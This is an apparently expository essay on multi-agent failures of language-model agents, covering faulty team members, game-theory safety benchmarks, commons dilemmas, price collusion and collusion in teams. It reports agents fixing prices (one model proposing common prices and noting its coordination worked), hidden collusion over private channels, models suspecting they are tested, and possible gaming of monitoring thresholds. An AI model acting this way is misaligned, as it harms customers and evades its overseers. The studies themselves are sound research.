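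The way a team divides its work also affects how much a faulty member harms its performance. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compares three team structures built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. A faulty member reduced accuracy by 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent oversees the others, by 10.5% in flat teams of equals, and by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The ranking was the same for both models and for both ways of making an agent faulty.

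One way to corrupt the agent was to rewrite its instructions, and the other was to insert errors directly into its messages. With GPT-3.5, the inserted errors did slightly more damage, because agents with bad instructions gradually stopped following them and began to correct their mistakes when teammates asked. Byzantine players in the theory never do this, so a test that relies on bad instructions may understate the damage a determined attacker could do.

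Faulty agents need not be attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts weak models as faulty and compares the agents' accuracy before and after six rounds of messages. The comparison shows whether discussion corrects the weak agents or misleads the strong ones.

The researchers who compared the three structures think hierarchies did best because the top agent sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong. The filter also relies on comparing several messages, which an agent in a chain can't do if it hears only from the agent before it. If this explanation is right, a hierarchy should offer much less protection when the top agent is faulty.

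## What do tests of language-model agents in specified games show?

If researchers write down a game's payoffs in advance, they can work out the best outcome and count how often language models reach it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, using 1,535 short stories about AI risks, each based on one of six two-player games.

### From a risk to a game

They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has 1,612 usable entries. For each entry, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified whether the risk was strategic, meaning that it involved several parties whose choices affect one another, and which of the six games could describe it. It classified 604 entries as strategic. The others included single-system failures and technical reliability problems, where a game would add little.

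The strategic risks fitted three games each on average. Suppose two rival countries can each limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. If each most wants to accelerate alone and fears falling behind more than an arms race, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If instead each fears the arms race most, it is a game of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. If each likes mutual limits best but dreads being the only one to accept them, it is a Stag Hunt. We can't tell from a catalogue entry about an arms race which game applies, but the remedy depends on it. In the Stag Hunt, convincing each side that the other will hold back is enough, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma that would only make accelerating more attractive. The average of three games may overstate the ambiguity, because GPT-5.1 was told to be generous about which games fit.

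GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 pairings of a risk with a game, told once from each player's side, and chose payoffs between −10 and 10. The stories describe the outcomes in words, without the payoff numbers. GPT-5.1 also graded the results for realism and for fit with the intended game, and 84.5% passed, including nearly all the Prisoner's Dilemmas but only 65% of the Stag Hunts.

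A model's grading of its own work is a weak check, so Cobben and colleagues added two more. A program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in 1,530 of the 1,535 stories. Two members of the research team also read 30 stories without the payoffs and named the game behind each. They gave the same answer for 26, which suggests that the stories have a recognisable structure. But the sample is small, and both readers could name the same wrong game.

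### Scores by game

Each model answered for both players, seeing one side's story at a time, so this was in effect self-play. A pair of choices counts as a success if no other pair would give the two players a higher total payoff. The last column shows how the score changes in cross-play, where the two players are different models:

| Game | The difficulty | Stories | Success in self-play | Change in cross-play |
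|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the other does | 490 | 47% | −13 points |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but if neither does, both get their worst outcome | 379 | 77% | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | The best outcome takes both players, and trying for it alone is the worst | 317 | 57% | −7 |
| Coordination | Any matching choice will do, but the players can't talk | 180 | 80% | −8 |
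| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but each prefers a different option | 141 | 47% | +6 |
| No Conflict | None (included as a check) | 28 | 100% | 0 |

The models succeeded in 61% of all stories. This measure is stricter than the rate of cooperation because both copies must make the right choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies defected in 32% of stories, and in about another fifth they mostly made different choices. About 57% of individual choices in that game were therefore cooperative.

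Individual models varied widely around these averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of stories, and both copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 76% of all stories, compared with 63% for the much newer GPT-5.2. Newer releases have since overtaken all fifteen models, and the providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers could test them again. The other thirteen gave stable results, with a model's score typically varying by less than two points over five runs on 278 of the stories.

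Even a stable ranking on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four other safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. None of the four covered multi-agent risks, so this result is a reason to be cautious about the ranking of the fifteen models but does not test it directly.

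The score of 47% in the Battle of the Sexes is close to the best that two copies can do without a shared cue. Suppose each copy follows the same rule and chooses its own favourite with probability $p$. They match only when one chooses its own favourite and the other gives way, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, or at most 50%. To do better, they need a cue that looks the same from both sides, such as which option is the usual industry standard. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68%. Different models do slightly better together than copies do because a model that usually chooses its own favourite will often match one that usually gives way.

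Cues also matter in the plain Coordination game, where many models pick the option listed first. With the payoffs shown, the models matched in about 85% of stories, but they lost 10.5 points on average when the researchers shuffled the order of the options.

Self-play makes this kind of coordination look safer than it is, because two copies have the same habits. The cars that blocked an ambulance are an extreme case. GPT-3.5 models drove them, each trained on a different driving convention with examples that GPT-4 wrote and people reviewed. Testing each model only with a copy of itself would probably have missed the problem, since both cars would have pulled over to the same side. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but a better model with the wrong convention would face the same difficulty.

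### Do the models act on the written payoffs?

Cobben and colleagues ran the same games again with the payoffs added to the story, and then with the payoffs alone and the choices labelled A and B. Adding the numbers to the story lowered the success rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 points on average. The GPT-5 models accounted for much of this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. Removing the story had a much larger effect on the Prisoner's Dilemma:

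| Model | Both cooperate, story only | Both cooperate, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |

Across the 14 models that took both versions, mutual cooperation fell from 50% to about 3%.

Removing the story does not make models play the equilibrium in every game. In Chicken, two drivers who both swerve are not in equilibrium, since either could gain by going straight. Yet the models reached that kind of outcome about as often without the story as with it. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players are in equilibrium whenever they choose the same option, the models did so 23 points less often without the story.

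One explanation for the Prisoner's Dilemma results is that the story changes the payoffs. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose that each defection also harms outsiders, such as patients or civilians, and that the model subtracts $h$ points for the harm its own defection would do:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
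| **Defect** | $5-h$ | $1-h$ |

If $h$ is less than 1, this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is between 1 and 2, the game becomes Chicken, because defecting is better only if the other player cooperates. If it is above 2, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. A model that cooperates in the story may therefore be playing well in a different game from the one the researchers specified.

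Another explanation is that models shown only the numbers recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer. When asked, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each identified the right game more than 95% of the time. Both explanations fit the results. Changing the harm to outsiders while keeping the players' payoffs the same would help to distinguish them.

The models' written reasoning fits the first explanation slightly better. Cobben and colleagues used another model to classify 12,255 pieces of reasoning by four of the models. When the pair succeeded, concern for total welfare appeared 21 percentage points more often, and maximising one's own payoff appeared 27 points less often. But Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned total welfare more than the other three and was also the most cooperative, so part of the pattern may only reflect differences between models.

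Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Researchers searched 2,666 pieces of reasoning from ten models and found signs of this suspicion in nine pieces (0.34%). This is somewhat reassuring, but they had only summaries of the reasoning for five of the models, and a model can notice that a situation is artificial without writing it down. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 begins by calling the story "a classic coordination game".

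### When is cooperation a success?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma whose written payoffs include everything a player cares about, defecting is better for that player whatever the other does. The models in these tests were advising one side, such as a defence minister or a company's head of security. An adviser that recommends cooperating in such a game gives its own principal a worse result to help the other side. Someone responsible for both sides, such as a regulator, could reasonably call mutual cooperation a success, but the score doesn't measure whether each model served its principal.

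Self-play hides this cost because a cooperative model always meets another cooperative model. To estimate what happens otherwise, Cobben and colleagues combined one model's answers for the first player with another model's answers for the second. They didn't need new runs, because no model had any information about its opponent. Average success fell by 6 points, from 63% to 57%. (The figure for self-play is higher than 61% here because it leaves out unreadable answers.)

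The most cooperative models' scores fell the most. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped by 21 points overall and by 44 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4. This is mostly arithmetic, because a model that nearly always cooperates succeeds about as often as its partners cooperate, and the other models did so only about 55% of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that always cooperates would average 1.65 against such partners, and one that always defects would average 3.2. When these two players meet, the benchmark counts the result as a failure for both, although the defector gets the highest payoff and the cooperator the lowest.

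The total also leaves out everyone except the two players. If they were competing sellers, cooperating could mean fixing prices, which researchers test for separately.

Adding up the players' payoffs is also a concern because GPT-5.1 invented the numbers. The researchers redrew them 1,000 times, keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes the same, and the ranking of the models barely changed. In Chicken, though, the outcome with the highest total payoff changed in 67% of the redraws, because mutual caution often ties with an outcome in which one side gives way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it never changed, but the researchers had required mutual cooperation to keep a higher total than one-sided defection. Without this requirement, a large enough payoff for a lone defector would give one-sided defection the highest total.

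### Telling models about a mechanism

A mechanism here is a change to a game meant to improve its outcome, such as a mediator or a binding contract. Cobben and colleagues tested five mechanisms on six models by adding a short passage to each story. The mediator passage raised the success rate from 62% to 93%, by far the largest improvement.

In that passage, a respected independent mediator privately recommends one of the two actions, which the researchers chose in advance because it leads to a good joint outcome. The result therefore shows that models usually follow good advice from an authority, but not that a mediator could work out the right advice in a real dispute or that the parties would accept it.

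In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Each model was told that the other side intended to swerve (with messages) or was committed to swerving by a binding legal agreement (with contracts). The best reply to someone who will certainly swerve is to go straight, and since each model was told the same thing about the other, both often went straight.

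A contract that bound both players to swerve would make a crash impossible. But the passage described only the other player's commitment to each model, and left each model free to choose either action. So the test shows what happens when two players each wrongly believe that only the other has promised to give way. To test the contract itself, the specification would have to remove the forbidden action or penalize it.

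### Changing the rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the mechanisms into the rules of four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small Traveller's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. Six models played in every combination, each told to maximise its own points.

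Without a mechanism, the modern models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o still cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. Earlier studies found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, cooperated less. Here Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected, as did Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The researchers suspect this is because developers now train even these models on examples of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated with its copy in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories about AI risks, so its behaviour depends on how researchers present the game and what goal they give it.

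Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so two players who always cooperate each get 2 / 0.2 = 10 points on average. Against a partner that stops cooperating for good after one defection, a player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

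Contracts work through payments between the players. If both agree that a defector pays the other player 2 points, a lone defector keeps only 1 point and the cooperator ends up with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator can achieve much the same by choosing moves for the players who delegate to it. It cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does, which protects that player from exploitation. The models had to propose contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

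The scores put universal defection at 0% and full cooperation at 100%. For the second column of scores, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most:

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their past moves | 32% | Not calculated |
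| The same, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The researchers prove that all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under each of them, so we couldn't have predicted from the theory that contracts would do so much better than reputation. Strangely, under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

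The models' scores can also be unequal when the average is high. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114%, more than it would have got from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, partly because it could be too generous to models that defected.

These results bear on the objection that each of the 1,535 stories is a single encounter. Cobben and colleagues reply that a single encounter already contains the tension between private and common interests that repeated play builds on. That is true, but repetition can still change a sensible player's choice. Under the repeated rules above, for example, a selfish player may do better by cooperating, so we can't infer from a model's choice in one round what it would do with a regular partner.

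The stories also use only symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and consequences. The researchers wanted to study cooperation without the effects of unequal power, but symmetric games leave out situations such as a person overseeing an AI system.

### Sharing a lake

In other tests, agents receive payoffs but also talk to each other and interact over time. Tewolde and colleagues say the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, drew attention to language models in social dilemmas that play out in words. An influential early example is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used to test whether groups of agents could share a resource without destroying it.

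In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the lake is full again every month. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow to 80, so the group can then take only 40 tons without shrinking the stock further. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently.

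Piatti and colleagues also wrote mathematically identical versions about a pasture and a polluted river. Four of the models, including Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run. Their agents got 20 units each, while a year of careful use would have brought them 120 each. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, but in only 5 of 15 when a selfish newcomer joined after three months. All these models are now obsolete.

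The researchers attributed most of the failures to poor foresight. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way helped groups survive longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%. But foresight may not be enough. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

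All the agents in GovSim have equal rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) changes this by giving one agent the power to take everything left.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents make their own laws by proposing rules as short computer programs, previewing the effects, and voting. The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small versions of GPT-5.4, which are newer than the models in the other tests but not the strongest current models.

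Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, every agent survived all twelve rounds in 52.5% of groups without laws and 75% of groups with them. The improvement may be real, but it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running six such comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable catch shrank to 28 units, while five agents needed 35. Laws made almost no difference, raising the share of groups that succeeded from zero to 2.5%. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury raised that share to 27.5%, mostly because the agents passed laws to share out the reserve. Without a reserve, four agents could live on 28 units, so removing one member early could have saved the rest. The agents often proposed laws to do this but almost never passed them when the preview showed which agent would be removed.

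To find out why, Rehm had agents vote on different versions of one conservation law that could remove a member. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named somebody who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the removal would come only in a later crisis. These outcomes aren't quite the same, since an agent might hope that the crisis never comes. But most voters described the removal in their own words, so they hadn't simply overlooked it, and showing them the law's full code did not close the gap.

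## How is unwanted cooperation modelled and measured?

Unlike agents that take too much from a shared lake, two firms that sell the same product can do harm by producing too little, because scarcity raises the price. Both firms earn more if both hold back, so neither is the other's victim. The agents that run the firms need not have a bad metric either, since profit may be exactly what their owners want. As with the two sellers earlier, the harm appears only when we count the effect on customers.

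### Two firms and their customers

Suppose each firm chooses how much to produce, and both then sell at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 10 to make. If firm 1 produces $q_1$ and firm 2 produces $q_2$, firm 1's profit is

$$\pi_1 = (90 - q_1 - q_2)\,q_1$$

and its best output is $(90 - q_2)/2$. The same goes for firm 2, so in the only Nash equilibrium both produce 30. Economists call this a Cournot game, after Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

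Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay. In this market, it equals half the square of total output.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent play | 30, 30 | 40 | 900, 900 | 1,800 |
| Both hold back | 22.5, 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5, 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Firm 1 cheats | 33.75, 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139, 759 | 1,582 |

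By holding back together, the firms gain 225 between them and the customers lose 787.5.

### Why the firms might not cheat

If the firms meet only once, each does better by cheating. Now suppose they meet every month, and each gives next month's profit a weight of $\delta$ relative to this month's. Each produces 22.5 until the other cheats, and then produces 30 forever. Economists call this plan a grim trigger. A cheat gains about 127 once and loses 112.5 in every later month, so holding back is at least as good if

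$$\frac{1012.5}{1-\delta} \ge 1139.06 + \frac{900\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

This is true when $\delta$ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The firms don't need to talk or sign anything.

Both firms have to be patient, though, because a firm with a $\delta$ of 0.4 would cheat however patient its rival was. The threat also fails if a firm can't tell that the other has cheated. Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, and with five $\delta$ has to be at least 0.64.

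Producing 30 every month is also an equilibrium, whatever $\delta$ is. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular learning process will reach. Researchers need experiments to find that out.

### An index of collusion

To compare experiments, we can place the observed profit $\pi$ between the profit from independent play, $\pi_N$, and the highest profit the firms could earn together, $\pi_M$:

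$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Independent play scores 0 and full collusion scores 1. If the two firms above earn 990 each, the index is 90/112.5, or 0.8.

The index depends on which game we use for the benchmark. If firms with identical products set prices instead of quantities, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so competition drives the price down to about 10 and profits to about zero. A profit of 900 each would then score 0.89, although it scores 0 in the quantity game.

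The index also doesn't measure the harm to customers directly. The two firms earn 990 each whether their total output is 51.7 or 38.3, because restricting output too far lowers their own profits. Consumer surplus is about 1,337 in the first case and 733 in the second.

### Programs that learn to set prices

The best-known early evidence comes from experiments that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Their pricing programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the programs, with enough time to learn, kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had instructed them to collude. They responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them back to a high level.

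Economists disagree about whether this would happen in real markets. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors could exploit a firm that used it. Later studies cited by Bichler and colleagues found that the result depended on how the programs explored and whether they were all alike. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion may arise because the programs explore poorly and never properly learn what a lower price would earn.

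Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB. But when UCB played against a copy of itself, prices stayed close to the maximum allowed. UCB favours options it has rarely tried and doesn't account for how its price will affect its rival's later prices. High prices can therefore last without a threat of punishment, and a high index alone doesn't show that the sellers are enforcing an agreement.

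The little evidence available from real markets gives some reason for concern. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. If the algorithms had simply helped each station set better prices, we would expect a station to benefit from adopting one alone.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can start setting prices without the long training period. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 periods. Each agent knew its own costs and could see both sellers' recent prices, but it didn't know how demand worked. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding, and could communicate only through their prices.

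The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that profit was important, and the second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. With the first, profits came close to the most a monopolist could have earned, which corresponds to an index near 1. They found similar results in early 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

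To find out why, the researchers examined the plans that the agents wrote for themselves, some of which mentioned avoiding a price war. They then returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its price again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by a similar amount. The plans therefore influenced the prices, but fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war.

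The agents also reacted to each other's prices. With the profit-focused instructions, an agent charged about 0.10 less in the period after a rival cut its price by 1, and about half of that change carried over to the following period. This looks like punishment, but it is much milder than a grim trigger. The estimate also comes from prices that the agents happened to set, so we can't tell how they would have responded to a large cut.

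Asking a model about its intentions isn't a reliable check. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it wouldn't.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and made agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods:

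| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first three rows fit the theory, since impatience and poor information weaken the threat of punishment. The 36% for three agents is surprising, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they colluded more fully. In the quantity game above, full collusion would raise the price by 37.5% with two firms and by 69% with three, because the competitive price falls when a firm joins. Differences between sellers don't always help customers. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the smaller followed the larger's lead, and prices ended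 up 21% above the competitive level.

How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high even with identical products if they chose a new price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods. When these agents competed with copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature to regulate. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

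If the sellers can exchange messages, they may not need to signal through prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. Claude later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Fines for dividing a market

Firms can also collude by dividing a market, so that each leaves one product to the other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models did this in a Cournot game with two firms and two products. In a companion study to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of game to compare three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules about competition. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a monitoring program checked the firms'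 outputs every round and applied published penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. It could regain good standing by making both products again.

For penalties to deter collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require

$$pS \ge \pi_C - \pi_N$$

where $p$ is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from that penalty, and $\pi_C$ is the profit from colluding. In the one-product game above, holding back together earns each firm an extra 112.5 a round. If there were a one in four chance of a penalty each round, it would have to cost at least 450.

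The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 using only the firms' outputs. The score rises if firms specialise more than they would in the Cournot equilibrium, or if one firm dominates a product more than it would there. An agent that writes about dividing the market but keeps producing as in the equilibrium therefore scores 0. There were 90 runs in each condition:

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
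|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Monitoring with fines lowered the average score in all six tested pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban did little overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that customers were worse off, however. In the original experiment, the price of each product was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and each was cheaper at a different product. The agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If we apply the scoring rules to these numbers, we get:

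| | Cheaper firm's output | Other firm's output | Price | Both firms' total profit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot equilibrium | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 2,889 | 0 |
| Highest joint profit | 60 | 0 | 70 | 3,600 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 | 4 |

The last row counts as severe collusion, although customers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than in the equilibrium. The firms have divided the market but produce too much to profit from it.

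The profits that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, or about 28 rounds of equilibrium profit. The original runs lasted 50 rounds. If the new runs were equally long, the firms earned only a little over half of their Cournot equilibrium profit.

The monitoring program also relied partly on the same measures as the score, and it sent the agents notices instructing them to diversify. The results are good evidence that agents respond to enforcement, but not that customers benefited. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the fixed thresholds.

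### Collusion inside a team

The members of a team should all work towards the same objective, unlike firms in a market, which should compete. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when some members of a team pursue another objective together. In one of their tasks, each agent in a software team chooses a job from a list. The team earns points for completed jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent chooses a job that suits it badly or two agents choose the same job. The agents first discuss their choices on a public channel. To test for collusion, the researchers also give two agents a private channel.

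They measure actions and messages separately. As in empirical game analysis, an agent's regret is the most it could have gained by switching alone. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. For example, if the others could each have earned 4 more points and the two colluders 1 more, the advantage is 3. To measure talk, another language model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Comparing the two measures gives four possibilities:

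| | Choices don't favour the pair | Choices favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages look innocent** | No sign of collusion | Hidden collusion |
| **Messages look collusive** | Attempted collusion | Direct collusion |

An advantage for the pair doesn't always mean a loss for the team, so the researchers also compare the team's total points with the best possible total. In a hospital task where one agent controls shared supplies, for example, coalitions that included this agent usually gained an advantage when they tried to help themselves, but the team did about as well as usual. When they tried to sabotage the team in ways that also hurt themselves, the team's loss rose from less than 10% of the possible range to between 16% and 30%.

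The main test covered 19 models, each run once with only the private channel added and once with an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward. With the instruction, the rating for collusive talk rose by at least one point in 15 models, and the pair's advantage increased in 15. With only the private channel, the rating rose by at least one point in 2 models, and the pair's advantage increased in 11.

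Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a private channel, but their statistical tests support a weaker claim. If the channel had no effect on the agents' choices, at least 11 of the 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time. The average advantage rose by 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The rating for collusive talk rose more reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71), but this is a small change on a scale where 1 means very weak hints.

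The researchers then ran more tests on GPT-4.1 mini and found an increase in advantage of 2.18 points (0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because its earlier result had been high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

Even agents told to collude may do it badly. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents made collusive plans, but their choices barely benefited them. Letting them choose first made little difference, although better jobs were still available. A monitor that read only their messages would have overestimated the damage.

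Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. But a private channel gives two agents more room to talk as well as secrecy, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the pair an extra channel that the whole team could read would help to separate them.

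## Which description does a given failure need?

Two sellers' prices may stay high because each seller fears a price war, because their pricing programs never learned what a lower price would earn, or because the programs don't optimize for earnings at all. These causes call for different remedies, so we need to know what kind of failure we have before choosing how to describe it.

A description is detailed enough if it reproduces what happened and predicts which changes would have prevented it. More detail takes effort and adds assumptions. We can therefore go through these questions in order, starting with the cheapest description:

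| Question | Simplest sufficient description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Were the agents optimising anything? | If not, the rules they followed or the step that went wrong | Why anyone chose those rules |
| Did one agent exploit another that could not respond? | A victim-and-opponent model | How the victim would adapt, and deals that could help both |
| Did a metric diverge from its goal, whatever the agents expected of each other? | A goal-and-metric model | How much restraint is right, given what the others do |
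| Did each agent's best action depend on what it expected of the others? | A game | Which equilibrium the agents will reach, if there are several |
| Is the harmed party outside the group? | Any of the above, with the outsider's loss added | Outsiders that nobody thought of |

"Could not respond" means that the victim could not change its policy, like the frozen copies of KataGo.

To separate a bad metric from mistaken expectations, we can imagine telling each agent exactly what the others will do. In the threshold example, agents that maximise their own numbers would still choose 4, so the metric is the problem. Agents that share the goal would change their choices, so we need a game to describe the failure.

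Taken literally, these questions miss the Prisoner's Dilemma, because no player's metric is wrong and defecting is best whatever a player expects the other to do. We should therefore also describe a failure as a game when agents with good metrics could all have done better by changing their actions together.

The question about outsiders comes last, but it applies to every failure, whatever the earlier answers were.

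### Two pricing bots

In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost over a million dollars each. As Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains, he worked out why by checking the page repeatedly. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

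$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$$

This is an increase of about 27% per round, so the prices doubled about every three rounds. If we start from profnath's first recorded price of $1,730,045.91 and apply only these two rules, we get:

| When | Prices from the two rules | Prices that Eisen recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The next day | $2,783,492 and $2,788,232 | Both nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart |
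| Later that day | $3,536,674 (bordeebook) | $3,536,675.57 |
| Eight rounds later | $23,698,690 (bordeebook) | $23,698,655.93, the peak |

The rules predict the peak to within $35, and the error probably comes from rounding in the multipliers. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) gives the same final price. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. The old multipliers would have produced about $217 or $275 around then, so at least one seller may have changed its rule.

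Neither rule refers to sales, costs or what the other seller will do next, so the bots weren't optimising anything. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices would have risen forever for any bordeebook multiplier above about 1.0017 and fallen towards zero for any lower one. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

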